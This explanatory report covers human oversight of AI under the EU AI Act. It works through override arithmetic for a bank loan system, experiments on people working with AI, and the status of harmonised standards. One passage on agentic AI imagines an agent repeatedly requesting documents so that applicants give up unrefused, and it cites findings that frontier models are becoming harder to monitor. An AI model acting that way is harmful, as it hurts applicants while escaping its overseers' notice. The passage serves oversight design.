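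Even a conscientious officer can lack suitable motives. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Fear of blame can have the same effect. If a borrower defaults after the officer overrode the system, the loss is clearly her responsibility, but if she followed the system, she can point to its recommendation. This gives her a reason to agree with the system even when she thinks it is wrong. A bank could weaken that incentive by reviewing the recommendations she accepted as carefully as the ones she overrode.

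The organisation has to bring these conditions together, and Gaube and colleagues argue that this usually takes several levels of oversight. At the bank, the officer would handle individual applications, an analyst would look for problems across thousands of them, and a compliance officer could require the bank to change or suspend the system. The analyst might find that officers override refusals for salaried applicants far more often than for self-employed ones, a pattern that no single officer could see.

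Adding overseers does not automatically improve oversight. Gaube and colleagues tested a template for documenting oversight on examples from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example had two designated overseers, and filling in the template exposed a risk that each would leave the checking to the other. The same could happen with the two people who must confirm a biometric match, which may be why the Act requires them to confirm it separately.

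The exercise showed that the template helps people find weaknesses in a plan, but it did not test whether organisations that meet the conditions make fewer harmful decisions. The conditions are more convincing as a way to diagnose failure, since it is hard to see how an officer who lacks authority or information could correct anything. Even when an organisation meets all of them, the officer's corrections may be wrong.

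### When overrides reduce errors

Whether they are right often enough is a matter of arithmetic. Let e be the system's error rate, h the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Assume that each decision is a simple yes or no, so that overriding a wrong output always produces the right one. Then:

error rate with oversight = e(1 − h) + f(1 − e)

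The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Oversight reduces the total only if:

h·e > f·(1 − e)

Suppose an updated version of the loan system has an error rate of 8 percent, so it makes 800 errors in 10,000 applications. An officer who catches 40 percent of them corrects 320 and leaves 480. If she also wrongly overrides 5 percent of the 9,200 correct recommendations, she adds 460 errors, and the total rises from 800 to 940. If she wrongly overrides only 2 percent, she adds 184, and the total falls from 800 to 664.

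The break-even point comes when the officer wrongly overrides about 3.5 percent of correct recommendations. Even at one in 20, her mistakes outnumber her corrections because so many of the recommendations are correct. Oversight reduces errors only if more than half of her overrides are right. In the first case 41 percent are, and in the second 63 percent. This condition gets harder to meet as the system improves, including through better data.

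The average can hide where an officer helps. Suppose that the updated system is wrong for 4 percent of the 8,000 salaried applicants and 24 percent of the 2,000 self-employed ones, and that the officer catches 40 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of correct recommendations in both groups:

| | Salaried | Self-employed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
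| System's errors | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Errors the officer corrects | 128 | 192 | 320 |
| Errors the officer adds | 384 | 76 | 460 |
| Errors after oversight | 576 | 364 | 940 |

Her reviews make decisions worse for salaried applicants and better for the self-employed. If she reviewed only the self-employed, there would be 684 errors in total, and she would have 8 files a day instead of 40. The extra time might well improve her judgement. This arrangement would produce the fewest errors, but it could also create the greatest legal difficulty, because the bank would decide 8,000 applications without human review, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

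A bank would also struggle to measure h and f. It sees repayment only on loans it makes, so it can check an officer's overrides when she approves an applicant but not when she refuses one. It could get a better estimate by mixing old applications with known outcomes into officers' ordinary work, although its old records mostly cover people who got loans. Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which overseers missed errors or introduced new ones, so a bank should not assume that its officers are on the right side of the break-even point.

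### Costs, appeals and responsibility

The formula counts every error equally, but errors rarely do equal harm. In the case where errors rise to 940, suppose that the 320 errors the officer corrects are loans that would have defaulted, each costing the bank €10,000, and that the 460 errors she adds are refusals of people who would have repaid, each costing the bank €2,000 in lost profit. The bank saves €3.2 million and loses €0.92 million, so it has good reason to keep her, but the 460 people she wrongly refused have reason to object. Whether oversight is effective therefore depends on whose losses count, and Article 14 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not the bank's profits.

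Oversight also has purposes other than reducing errors. One aim of the Korean Act is to protect human dignity. One way to respect an applicant's dignity is to let her explain her case to someone who can understand it and change the outcome, particularly if her reason for a missed payment does not fit any field on the form. OMB lists as a risk of AI its use in settings where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible. A person might accept a slightly higher chance of error if someone will take responsibility for the decision.

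Appeals can serve both purposes. If people who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal than those rightly refused, a reviewer of appeals sees a much higher proportion of errors than an officer who reads every file. If 30 percent of appealed refusals were wrong, a reviewer who caught 40 percent of those errors could overturn up to 17 percent of the correct refusals before doing more harm than good. But appeals only help people who know they can appeal and have the time, and they don't reveal loans that the system approved but should have refused.

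Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations may make overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and then scapegoat them when it happens. An officer with 40 files a day and a slow override form might be blamed for a decision that her employer and the provider had effectively made. An applicant who learns that "a member of staff reviewed your application" may also trust the decision more than it deserves. Human review provides no benefits to dignity or accountability if it is a formality.

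### Agents that act in many steps

The loan system makes one recommendation per application, which gives the officer an obvious moment to intervene. An AI agent instead pursues a goal through a series of actions, choosing each one as it goes. Suppose the bank replaces the system with an agent that requests documents, checks them, orders credit reports and writes to applicants. If the agent takes 50 steps per application and handles 40 applications a day, an officer who checked every step in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds per step.

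Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that more staff would not solve the problem. Approving each step defeats the purpose of using an agent, and reviewing overall patterns afterwards may come too late to prevent harm. In their example, an agent manages email for the leader of a research group. It has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, but over a week it disproportionately declines meetings with students, whom she believes she has a duty to support.

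The bank's agent could do something similar. It might ask recent arrivals in the country for one more document, and then another, each time for a defensible reason. Many would give up without ever being refused, so an officer would have no refusal to override.

Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of the work of oversight before the agent starts, by writing down the conditions under which it may act. They identify four kinds of content, which the bank might fill in like this:

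- **Purposes:** Put together a complete application file within five working days.
- **Boundaries:** The agent may write to applicants and order credit reports. It may not contact employers or refuse a loan.
- **Considerations:** Do not ask for more paperwork than the decision needs.
- **Escalation triggers:** Pass the file to an officer before a third request for documents. Alert a manager if any group of applicants gives up at twice the usual rate.

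Afterwards, people review what the agent did and revise the conditions. This resembles how a manager delegates work to an employee, but Baum and colleagues note that an employee picks up an organisation's values through training and conversation, and a manager can ask the employee whether she has understood. The bank has to spell out much more for an agent, and will not think of everything the first time.

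The bank can also enforce some of the four kinds of content more firmly than others. It can prevent the agent from refusing loans by giving it no access to that function. It cannot block "more paperwork than the decision needs" in the same way, because that depends on how the agent interprets the instruction, so the bank has to rely on the model's training and on later inspection. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models, the most capable ones, are becoming harder to oversee. That makes limits on access more attractive than limits that work only if someone notices a breach.

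Baum and colleagues argue for the proposal philosophically and do not test it on a working agent. They believe it is compatible with Article 14, and they present advance limits as an addition to monitoring and intervention. Under the current text, these limits could not replace either one, because overseers must be able to override a high-risk system in any particular situation and halt it while it is in use. A stop button cannot recall a loan the agent has already paid out, so the bank would do better to make the agent wait for an officer's approval before taking any step that nobody can undo.

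## What experiments show about human oversight

Only measurement can show whether an overseer removes more errors than she adds. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines oversight as effective if human involvement has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, but the results are easy to misread because whether the impact counts as positive depends on the alternative it is compared with.

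### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same screen design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. These are the shares of correct answers for two of them:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
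| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 69 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. A company deciding whether to give its staff an AI tool would care about the improvement over people working alone, but a legislator deciding whether to require a human overseer would care about the drop from the AI's own accuracy.

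Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in over 95 percent of these systems.

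They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. This fits the results for the birds and the hotel reviews, but it is a hypothesis, because nobody tested it by making the same people better or worse at the task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies and checking small samples of the agents' work themselves. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (by 0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, although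 the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Both patterns are exploratory, because experiments that divided the work or gave explanations also differed in other ways.

As AI systems improve, more tasks will presumably resemble the hotel reviews. But most of these experiments measured average performance, while Article 14 is about harm to people. An overseer could lower average accuracy slightly and still be worth having if she prevented the worst mistakes or the most unfair ones.

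### Bank and hiring staff with a biased adviser

The JRC tested whether overseers prevent unfair decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources (HR) professionals in Italy and Germany whose jobs involve the kinds of decisions studied.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AIs that predicted who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

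Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. The HR staff earned more if the person they hired did more sums, and the bankers if their borrower repaid more. Of the participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair one and 477 had the discriminatory one. The researchers told them which kind they had, and warned the last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs equally often, but their choices were only weakly in line with the AI's ratings. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The longer report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), adds that participants rated the two AIs as equally fair. How much they said they relied on the AI also had no significant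 relation to how often they followed it, so a bank could learn little about its officers' actual reliance on AI by asking them.

Ignoring the advice was expensive:

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid by the borrowers bankers chose | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Repaid by the borrowers the AI recommended | – | 115 | 120 |
| Sums done by the people HR staff chose | 59 | 60 | 60 |
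| Sums done by the people the AI recommended | – | 61 | 65 |

Without an AI, the professionals did about as well as choosing at random, and they did no better with one. The table probably overstates the AIs' performance somewhat, because the researchers did not set aside separate test data.

The AIs still affected who was chosen. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the discriminatory AI, according to the conference paper, participants favoured men. The longer report's detailed results support a weaker claim, that both AIs reduced the preference for women and that the reversal was clearest among male participants.

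The discriminatory AI made participants less likely to choose Italians, and this effect was larger among Italian participants. The fair AI did not remove the bias German participants already had against Italians.

Participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred before making any choices, and these preferences predicted their decisions about equally well with either AI or without one. The researchers found no sign that prejudiced people used fair scores as a baseline to discriminate more precisely, a possibility they had considered.

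The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but the overseers look better when compared with the AI deciding alone. Always following the discriminatory AI would presumably have favoured men more than the participants did. They ignored much of its advice, which reduced the influence of its bias but also lost some of the benefit of its accuracy.

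The task was also artificial. Participants saw the same facts about each applicant as the AI, so they could add only their own way of weighing them. The interview score came from a questionnaire, and nobody could question the applicants. Some participants told the researchers afterwards that they doubted an AI could rate an interview at all and wanted feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

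### A trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a large Colorado county, where social workers had information that the algorithm lacked. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30 percent.

For 17 months from November 2020, the researchers randomly chose the families for which teams could see a risk score. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would take the child into foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new report. A team heard the report read aloud, could look up the score, and talked until everyone agreed. Workers kept full discretion and wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the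 cases where it was available.

Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the p-value of 0.068 was just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had specified the six outcomes in advance, but not the index. All six kinds of visit were less common among these children, which makes the combined result more convincing than any single one.

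The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by doing what the score suggested. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of those with high scores. Investigators found an injured child in about 11 percent of investigations when they had the score, compared with 6 percent without it.

The results on equality are weaker. The gaps in harm between other children and those who were Black, Hispanic, female or low-income shrank by 50 to 80 percent, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the authors later traced to a software problem. Among children with low scores, teams without the algorithm investigated Black children far more often than others, and this gap largely closed when teams had the score. That change was significant, but the trial included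 only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

These results compare workers who had the algorithm with workers who did not, so they show that the algorithm helped the workers. To test whether the workers improved on the algorithm, Grimon and Mills would have needed a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone. The law did not allow this, so they modelled this case instead.

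They took the families whose teams had no score and modelled a rule of investigating the 30 percent with the highest algorithm scores. Where this rule matched the team's decision, they used what happened to the child. Where only the team investigated, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the algorithm. Where only the rule called for an investigation, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation helps.

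Under realistic assumptions, children did better with workers and the algorithm together than with the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that the combination "would outperform" automation is therefore too strong for the results on harm. The evidence for the combination is stronger on fairness in who gets investigated, which takes fewer assumptions to estimate. Using the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated on their own.

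### Recruiters and judges

A Danish study also reports that recruiters and software together did better than either alone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where one of the authors works. For each vacancy, the software suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could look at the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search the CV database themselves.

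Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the software's list of suggested candidates and 0.854 when they used it. If the company had simply contacted the software's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.699. It was closest to 1, at 0.876, for candidates whom recruiters found through their own searches after looking at the list.

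But recruiters chose which lists to consult, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The software's suggestions were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699), which suggests that the two sets of vacancies differed from the start. The gap between 0.813 and 0.854 is small enough for such differences to matter. The comparison between recruiters' final choices and the software's suggestions is more reliable, because it covers the same vacancies and the recruiters' choices were clearly more balanced.

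It is unclear how the recruiters managed this. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, but the search results hid names, photos and gender. Perhaps the recruiters just searched more widely than the software did.

Judges have used risk scores for longer than recruiters have, but with less benefit. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and concluded that the scores have had modest effects at most. The first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, found no significant difference in errors about reoffending between decisions made with a score and without one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this result as strong evidence that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. But Grimon and Mills point out that the trial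 evaluated only one judge, which makes it weak evidence about judges in general.

Averages may also hide differences between judges. The review covers a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release defendants when the case file recorded aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm did not consider. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misbehavior.

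### Too much reliance and too little

Article 14 warns overseers about automation bias, and studies have found evidence of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 aviation experiment in which people cross-checked their instruments less when they had an automated aid, and a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), overreliance and complacency can persist even when a person formally makes the decision.

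The bankers and HR staff in the JRC experiment had the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. They rejected advice that would have earned them more money. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override scores too, with little sign that they rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score declined over time.

Article 14 does not mention algorithm aversion, although unwarranted distrust of a system can do as much damage as too much trust. If the loan system treats self-employed people fairly and the officer does not, each unnecessary override brings her prejudice back into the decision. Training that only warns her about trusting the system too much could lead her to override it more often.

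Low reliance on a biased system does not protect people from its bias either. The JRC's participants ignored so much of the AI's advice that they lost nearly all the benefit of its accuracy, yet the discriminatory version still biased them against Italian applicants. A bank would therefore learn little from an override rate alone. It would need to know which recommendations its officers override and how those cases turn out.

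### What could explain the differences

In the child protection trial and the JRC experiment, researchers varied only whether people had an AI and, in the JRC's case, which kind. A feature that the first study had and the second lacked is therefore not necessarily the reason one arrangement worked better than another. Most such explanations are conjecture, though some are well supported.

Private information is the most convincing possible explanation. The social workers had the new report, which was not an input to the algorithm, while the JRC's participants had no information that the AI lacked. Notes from the child protection meetings give this some support, since teams more often mentioned other family members and recent changes when they had the score, and neither was a main input to it. The judges who beat their algorithm also seem to have used details it did not have. However, no one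 has tested this explanation in these settings by randomly giving extra information to only some overseers.

Knowing what a system considers may help people use information it lacks. The social workers knew that the score summarised the past, so they could concentrate on the present. The JRC's participants also knew what their AI considered and could see its grade for each characteristic, but this did not help them, presumably because they had no other information to add. For the loan officer, the most useful part of the provider's instructions might be a list of what the model does not take into account.

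The evidence on whether more time improves oversight is mixed. The score did not significantly change how long the teams talked, and almost all of its benefit came in difficult cases, including those that took 15 minutes or more. Those cases took longer because they were hard, so this does not show that giving overseers more time would improve their decisions. At Jobindex, the balance between men and women improved at each step from the candidates recruiters glanced at to those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to closer scrutiny, but the recruiters chose whom to scrutinise.

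Teams made every decision in the child protection trial through group discussion, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the score. Larger teams showed greater gains in equality on some measures, but team size was not randomly assigned, and the overall reduction in harm did not clearly differ between larger and smaller teams.

The effect of incentives is harder to assess. The JRC paid its participants for good choices, but this was not enough to stop them from ignoring good advice. The researchers interviewed 13 of them and found that they generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. A loan officer who would override an unfair recommendation in an experiment might therefore accept it at work if she thought her bank preferred it. The interviews suggest this possibility, but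 there were too few to measure how likely it is.

The overseer's own preferences are the best-tested factor. The JRC measured participants' preferences before they made their choices, and those preferences predicted the choices whichever AI they had. This is a correlation, since nobody can assign prejudices at random, but it shows that a fair AI does not ensure fair decisions.

### When oversight becomes an excuse

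Requiring human oversight could do harm if oversight often fails, as Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). In his view, people cannot reliably do what the policies require of them, so oversight does not protect the public. Because the policies are written as if it does, they give agencies "a false sense of security" about adopting algorithms that they would otherwise have had to question. Oversight then makes a flawed system look legitimate and helps the agency avoid responsibility for the results.

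The first step of Green's argument is now too sweeping, because Grimon and Mills found a case where people using an algorithm protected children better than people without one, and probably at least as well as the algorithm alone. The second step, about how agencies behave, is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. For example, a bank that involves an officer in every decision can point to that officer when a journalist asks about its software, even if the officer never changes a decision.

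The officer may also take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The operator serves as a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology and the company behind it, because responsibility falls on the nearest person even if she had little control over what went wrong. Research on oversight still cites the essay, including *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026).

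In 2018, a self-driving car in the United States hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. According to an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its operator to take over 0.2 seconds before the crash. It had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes. The operator's job was to watch the road the whole time, so the late alert does not settle who was at fault. But the company relied on the operator to do a task that people are known to do badly.

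Another purpose of oversight is to assign responsibility to a person. *Better Together*, a legal article with nearly the same title as the child protection paper, lists this among the ways oversight could make AI fairer, since an AI system cannot itself be liable. Elish's argument adds the condition that responsibility should go to someone who could have changed the outcome.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticize the phrase "human in the loop". In an engineering control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means telling her what is going on, usually without expecting her to act. A company can use the phrase to suggest that a person helps control a system when that person is only kept informed. The paper calls this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing,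 and proposes asking anyone who says a human is in the loop of a decision what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

The test is better than one of the arguments for it, which is that better AI models may lead to worse outcomes. That argument relies on the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which does not show this. When the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone but still beat the person alone by 0.74 standard deviations. A better model can therefore improve decisions even if the pair falls further short of what the model would achieve alone.

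### Testing oversight before relying on it

The critics' arguments are strongest against oversight that nobody has tested. Green himself accepts that any of the proposed forms of oversight might be an effective compromise if it worked. The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended that the Act require randomised trials, as part of conformity assessment, to find out whether and how people can oversee each high-risk system. Article 14 of the final Act does not require such trials.

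Such trials would be demanding but feasible. In the loan example, the officer reduces the system's error rate from 8 to 6.64 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, the bank would need the system to decide about 5,700 applications and the officer to decide another 5,700. That is more than a year's applications, and the bank would have to let software refuse loans unsupervised.

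A bank could run a cheaper test by mixing old applications with known outcomes into officers' normal work, because it could then compare the system's recommendation with the officer's decision on the same file. About 2,100 files would be enough for the same officer. A provider could also pool results from several banks to see whether the same screen works for officers with different targets and training.

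Testing average errors would not have been enough in the JRC experiment, where the problem was who got chosen. The opinion piece also covers this case, saying that nobody should use a system in its current form if people cannot prevent its bias. The discriminatory AI would have failed that standard. Even with the fair AI, which would have passed, the bank would still have had to do something about the German staff who kept turning down Italians.

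## How standards and audits turn claims into evidence

A provider that tested its loan system and oversight screen on thousands of old files would still have to convince the bank that the tests were good. The bank can rarely repeat the tests, so it depends on others to define a good test and check whether the provider ran one. In the EU, harmonised standards are supposed to provide the definition, and conformity assessment is supposed to provide the check.

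### From a request to the Official Journal

The European Commission starts the standard-setting process by asking the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards that support particular articles of a law. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it first requested AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act had passed. It amended the request in 2025 to match the final requirements for high-risk systems.

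The two bodies set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to draft the standards, and national standards bodies send experts to it. Seven Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but they have no vote and do not write the text. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. If a standard said that providers "should" report error rates for each group, a provider could comply without reporting any.

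The draft then goes to enquiry, when national bodies and other interested groups can comment, and normally to a formal vote. An annex maps the standard's clauses to the legal provisions they support. Bisconti and Galisai say that independent consultants check this annex, but the Commission has decided to use its own staff for the AI Act. About a dozen officials practised this check on all the existing drafts in February 2025.

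If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity takes effect. Providers that follow the standard no longer have to justify their own methods from scratch, although an authority can still show that a product breaks the law. The European Parliament or a member state can object to the standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

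### Which systems providers may assess themselves

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before it puts a high-risk system on the market. Article 43 of the AI Act determines who does the assessing:

| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body |
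| AI in products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires, which is often a notified body |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can write itself if suitable standards are not available.

The loan system's provider may therefore carry out its own assessment. It checks its quality management system, examines whether the technical documentation shows compliance with the Act, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. The bank can conclude from the CE marking that the provider has accepted legal responsibility for the declaration, but not that anyone outside the company has tested the system.

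A market surveillance authority may check the system later. For credit systems used by banks, this is normally the national financial supervisor. The authority can demand the technical file and the data behind the system, and order the provider to correct or withdraw the product. But no authority can examine every product this closely, so many self-assessed systems will presumably never face such a check.

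If the high-risk rules applied today, a company selling face recognition would have to go to a notified body for assessment. It could not meet the condition for assessing itself, because the Commission has not cited standards for most of the requirements. Once those standards are cited, the company will be able to assess itself.

### The position in December 2026

EN 18286, on quality management, seems to be the only standard the Commission has cited under the AI Act so far. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 made the citation, which gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the citation's legal effect from 14 October 2026. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident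 reporting.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the other main standards as still under development in July:

| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data sets | 10 | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
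| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | Draft |

No standard on data, transparency or human oversight appears to have been cited since. JTC 21 finished one other European standard this year, on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

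EN 18286 changes much less for the three requirements than CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it says "this standard changes everything." CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) correctly says that EN 18286 addresses data quality and human oversight, but this is easy to misread because the standard covers how a company manages these subjects. The part on data management took up less than one page of CEN's October 2025 draft, which ran to more than 50 pages.

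A provider could follow EN 18286 exactly and have a documented procedure for deciding whether 100 test cases from recent arrivals are enough. If an authority thought 100 was too few, the presumption of conformity with Article 17 would not protect the provider under Article 10. The October draft defined quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, and an annex described how the standard relates to the other harmonised standards, most of which are not yet final.

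EN 18286 may still help the bank. The draft had separate sections on suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after release and serious incidents, all areas where problems commonly arise after a sale. A provider that retrains its model every quarter should at least have a set procedure for deciding when to retest it.

### Why the standards are late

A European standard takes six years on average to develop, according to European Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. At that pace, standards requested in 2023 would arrive in 2029, but the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were originally due to apply in August 2026.

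JTC 21 also had an unusually hard job because it began work while legislators were still negotiating the law, and the field had few settled test methods. In answers to a campaign group, the European Commission (2025) accepted that bringing fundamental rights into product safety rules might look like a new challenge. Engineers have much less experience testing whether a product discriminates than testing whether a toy breaks.

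In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would still go to its working group for final comments and then to enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version.

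The last step could leave known flaws in the first version of a standard. Suppose a consumer organisation points out during the enquiry that the data standard lets providers test on too few people from small groups. Even if JTC 21 agrees, the correction would have to wait for the second version, and providers could meanwhile claim a presumption of conformity under the first. The Commission could prevent this by refusing to cite the flawed text, but after such a long wait it would be under pressure to accept it.

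At least one standard will almost certainly miss the target, because the one on bias was still a draft in November 2026.

Legislators have postponed the rules as well, through the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the regulation, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because standards and national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing safety law, a year later than planned. Providers can comply without harmonised standards, but each would have to show that its own methods were adequate, and authorities would have to judge every method separately.

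### Why procedures are easier to specify than pass marks

Even the finished standards will probably contain few minimum scores, partly because two laboratories can test the same AI model and get different results. Bisconti and Galisai point out that many models can give different outputs for the same input, and that copying a laboratory's settings may not reproduce the conditions of real use. They suggest that standards require stable measurements instead of identical outputs. For the loan system, an assessor might run the same 1,000 files five times and require the error rate to stay within one percentage point, even if a few recommendations changed.

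Scores also go out of date as conditions change and providers update their models. A standard can deal with this by specifying which changes require a new test, without specifying the score.

The hardest problem is that the acceptable error rate depends on how a system is used. Bisconti and Galisai compare content moderation with medical diagnosis, where missing the same share of cases would do far more harm. A general AI standard that set one limit for both would be too strict for moderation or too lax for diagnosis.

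One proposal divides standards into two layers. General standards would set out methods, procedures and types of evidence for all AI systems, and "profiles" would set the thresholds that systems in particular sectors must meet. A profile for medical triage, for example, could set minimum rates for correctly identifying sick and healthy patients, and require the system's confidence estimates to be reliable across demographic groups.

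A lending profile would need carefully chosen error limits. The original loan system was wrong for 10 percent of all applicants and 30 percent of the self-employed, so it would meet an overall limit of 10 percent but fail a limit of 15 percent for every group. Limits for small groups are harder to test reliably because the samples are small. If the true error rate for recent arrivals were 20 percent, the system would still have about a 13 percent chance of meeting the 15 percent limit in a test with 100 of them.

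A sector committee would also have to choose the 15 percent figure, and the proposal doesn't make that choice easier. How many self-employed people a bank may wrongly refuse is a question of fairness as much as engineering. In medicine, the committee could build on established ways of assessing health technology. Financial supervisors already examine banks' credit models, but mainly to protect the banks from losses. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that sector regulators and digital regulators might each assume the other is responsible for a particular check.

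### Certified organisations and untested products

A company can show buyers some evidence before European standards are available by obtaining certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for developing or using AI. Independent certification bodies carry out the audits, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for those bodies.

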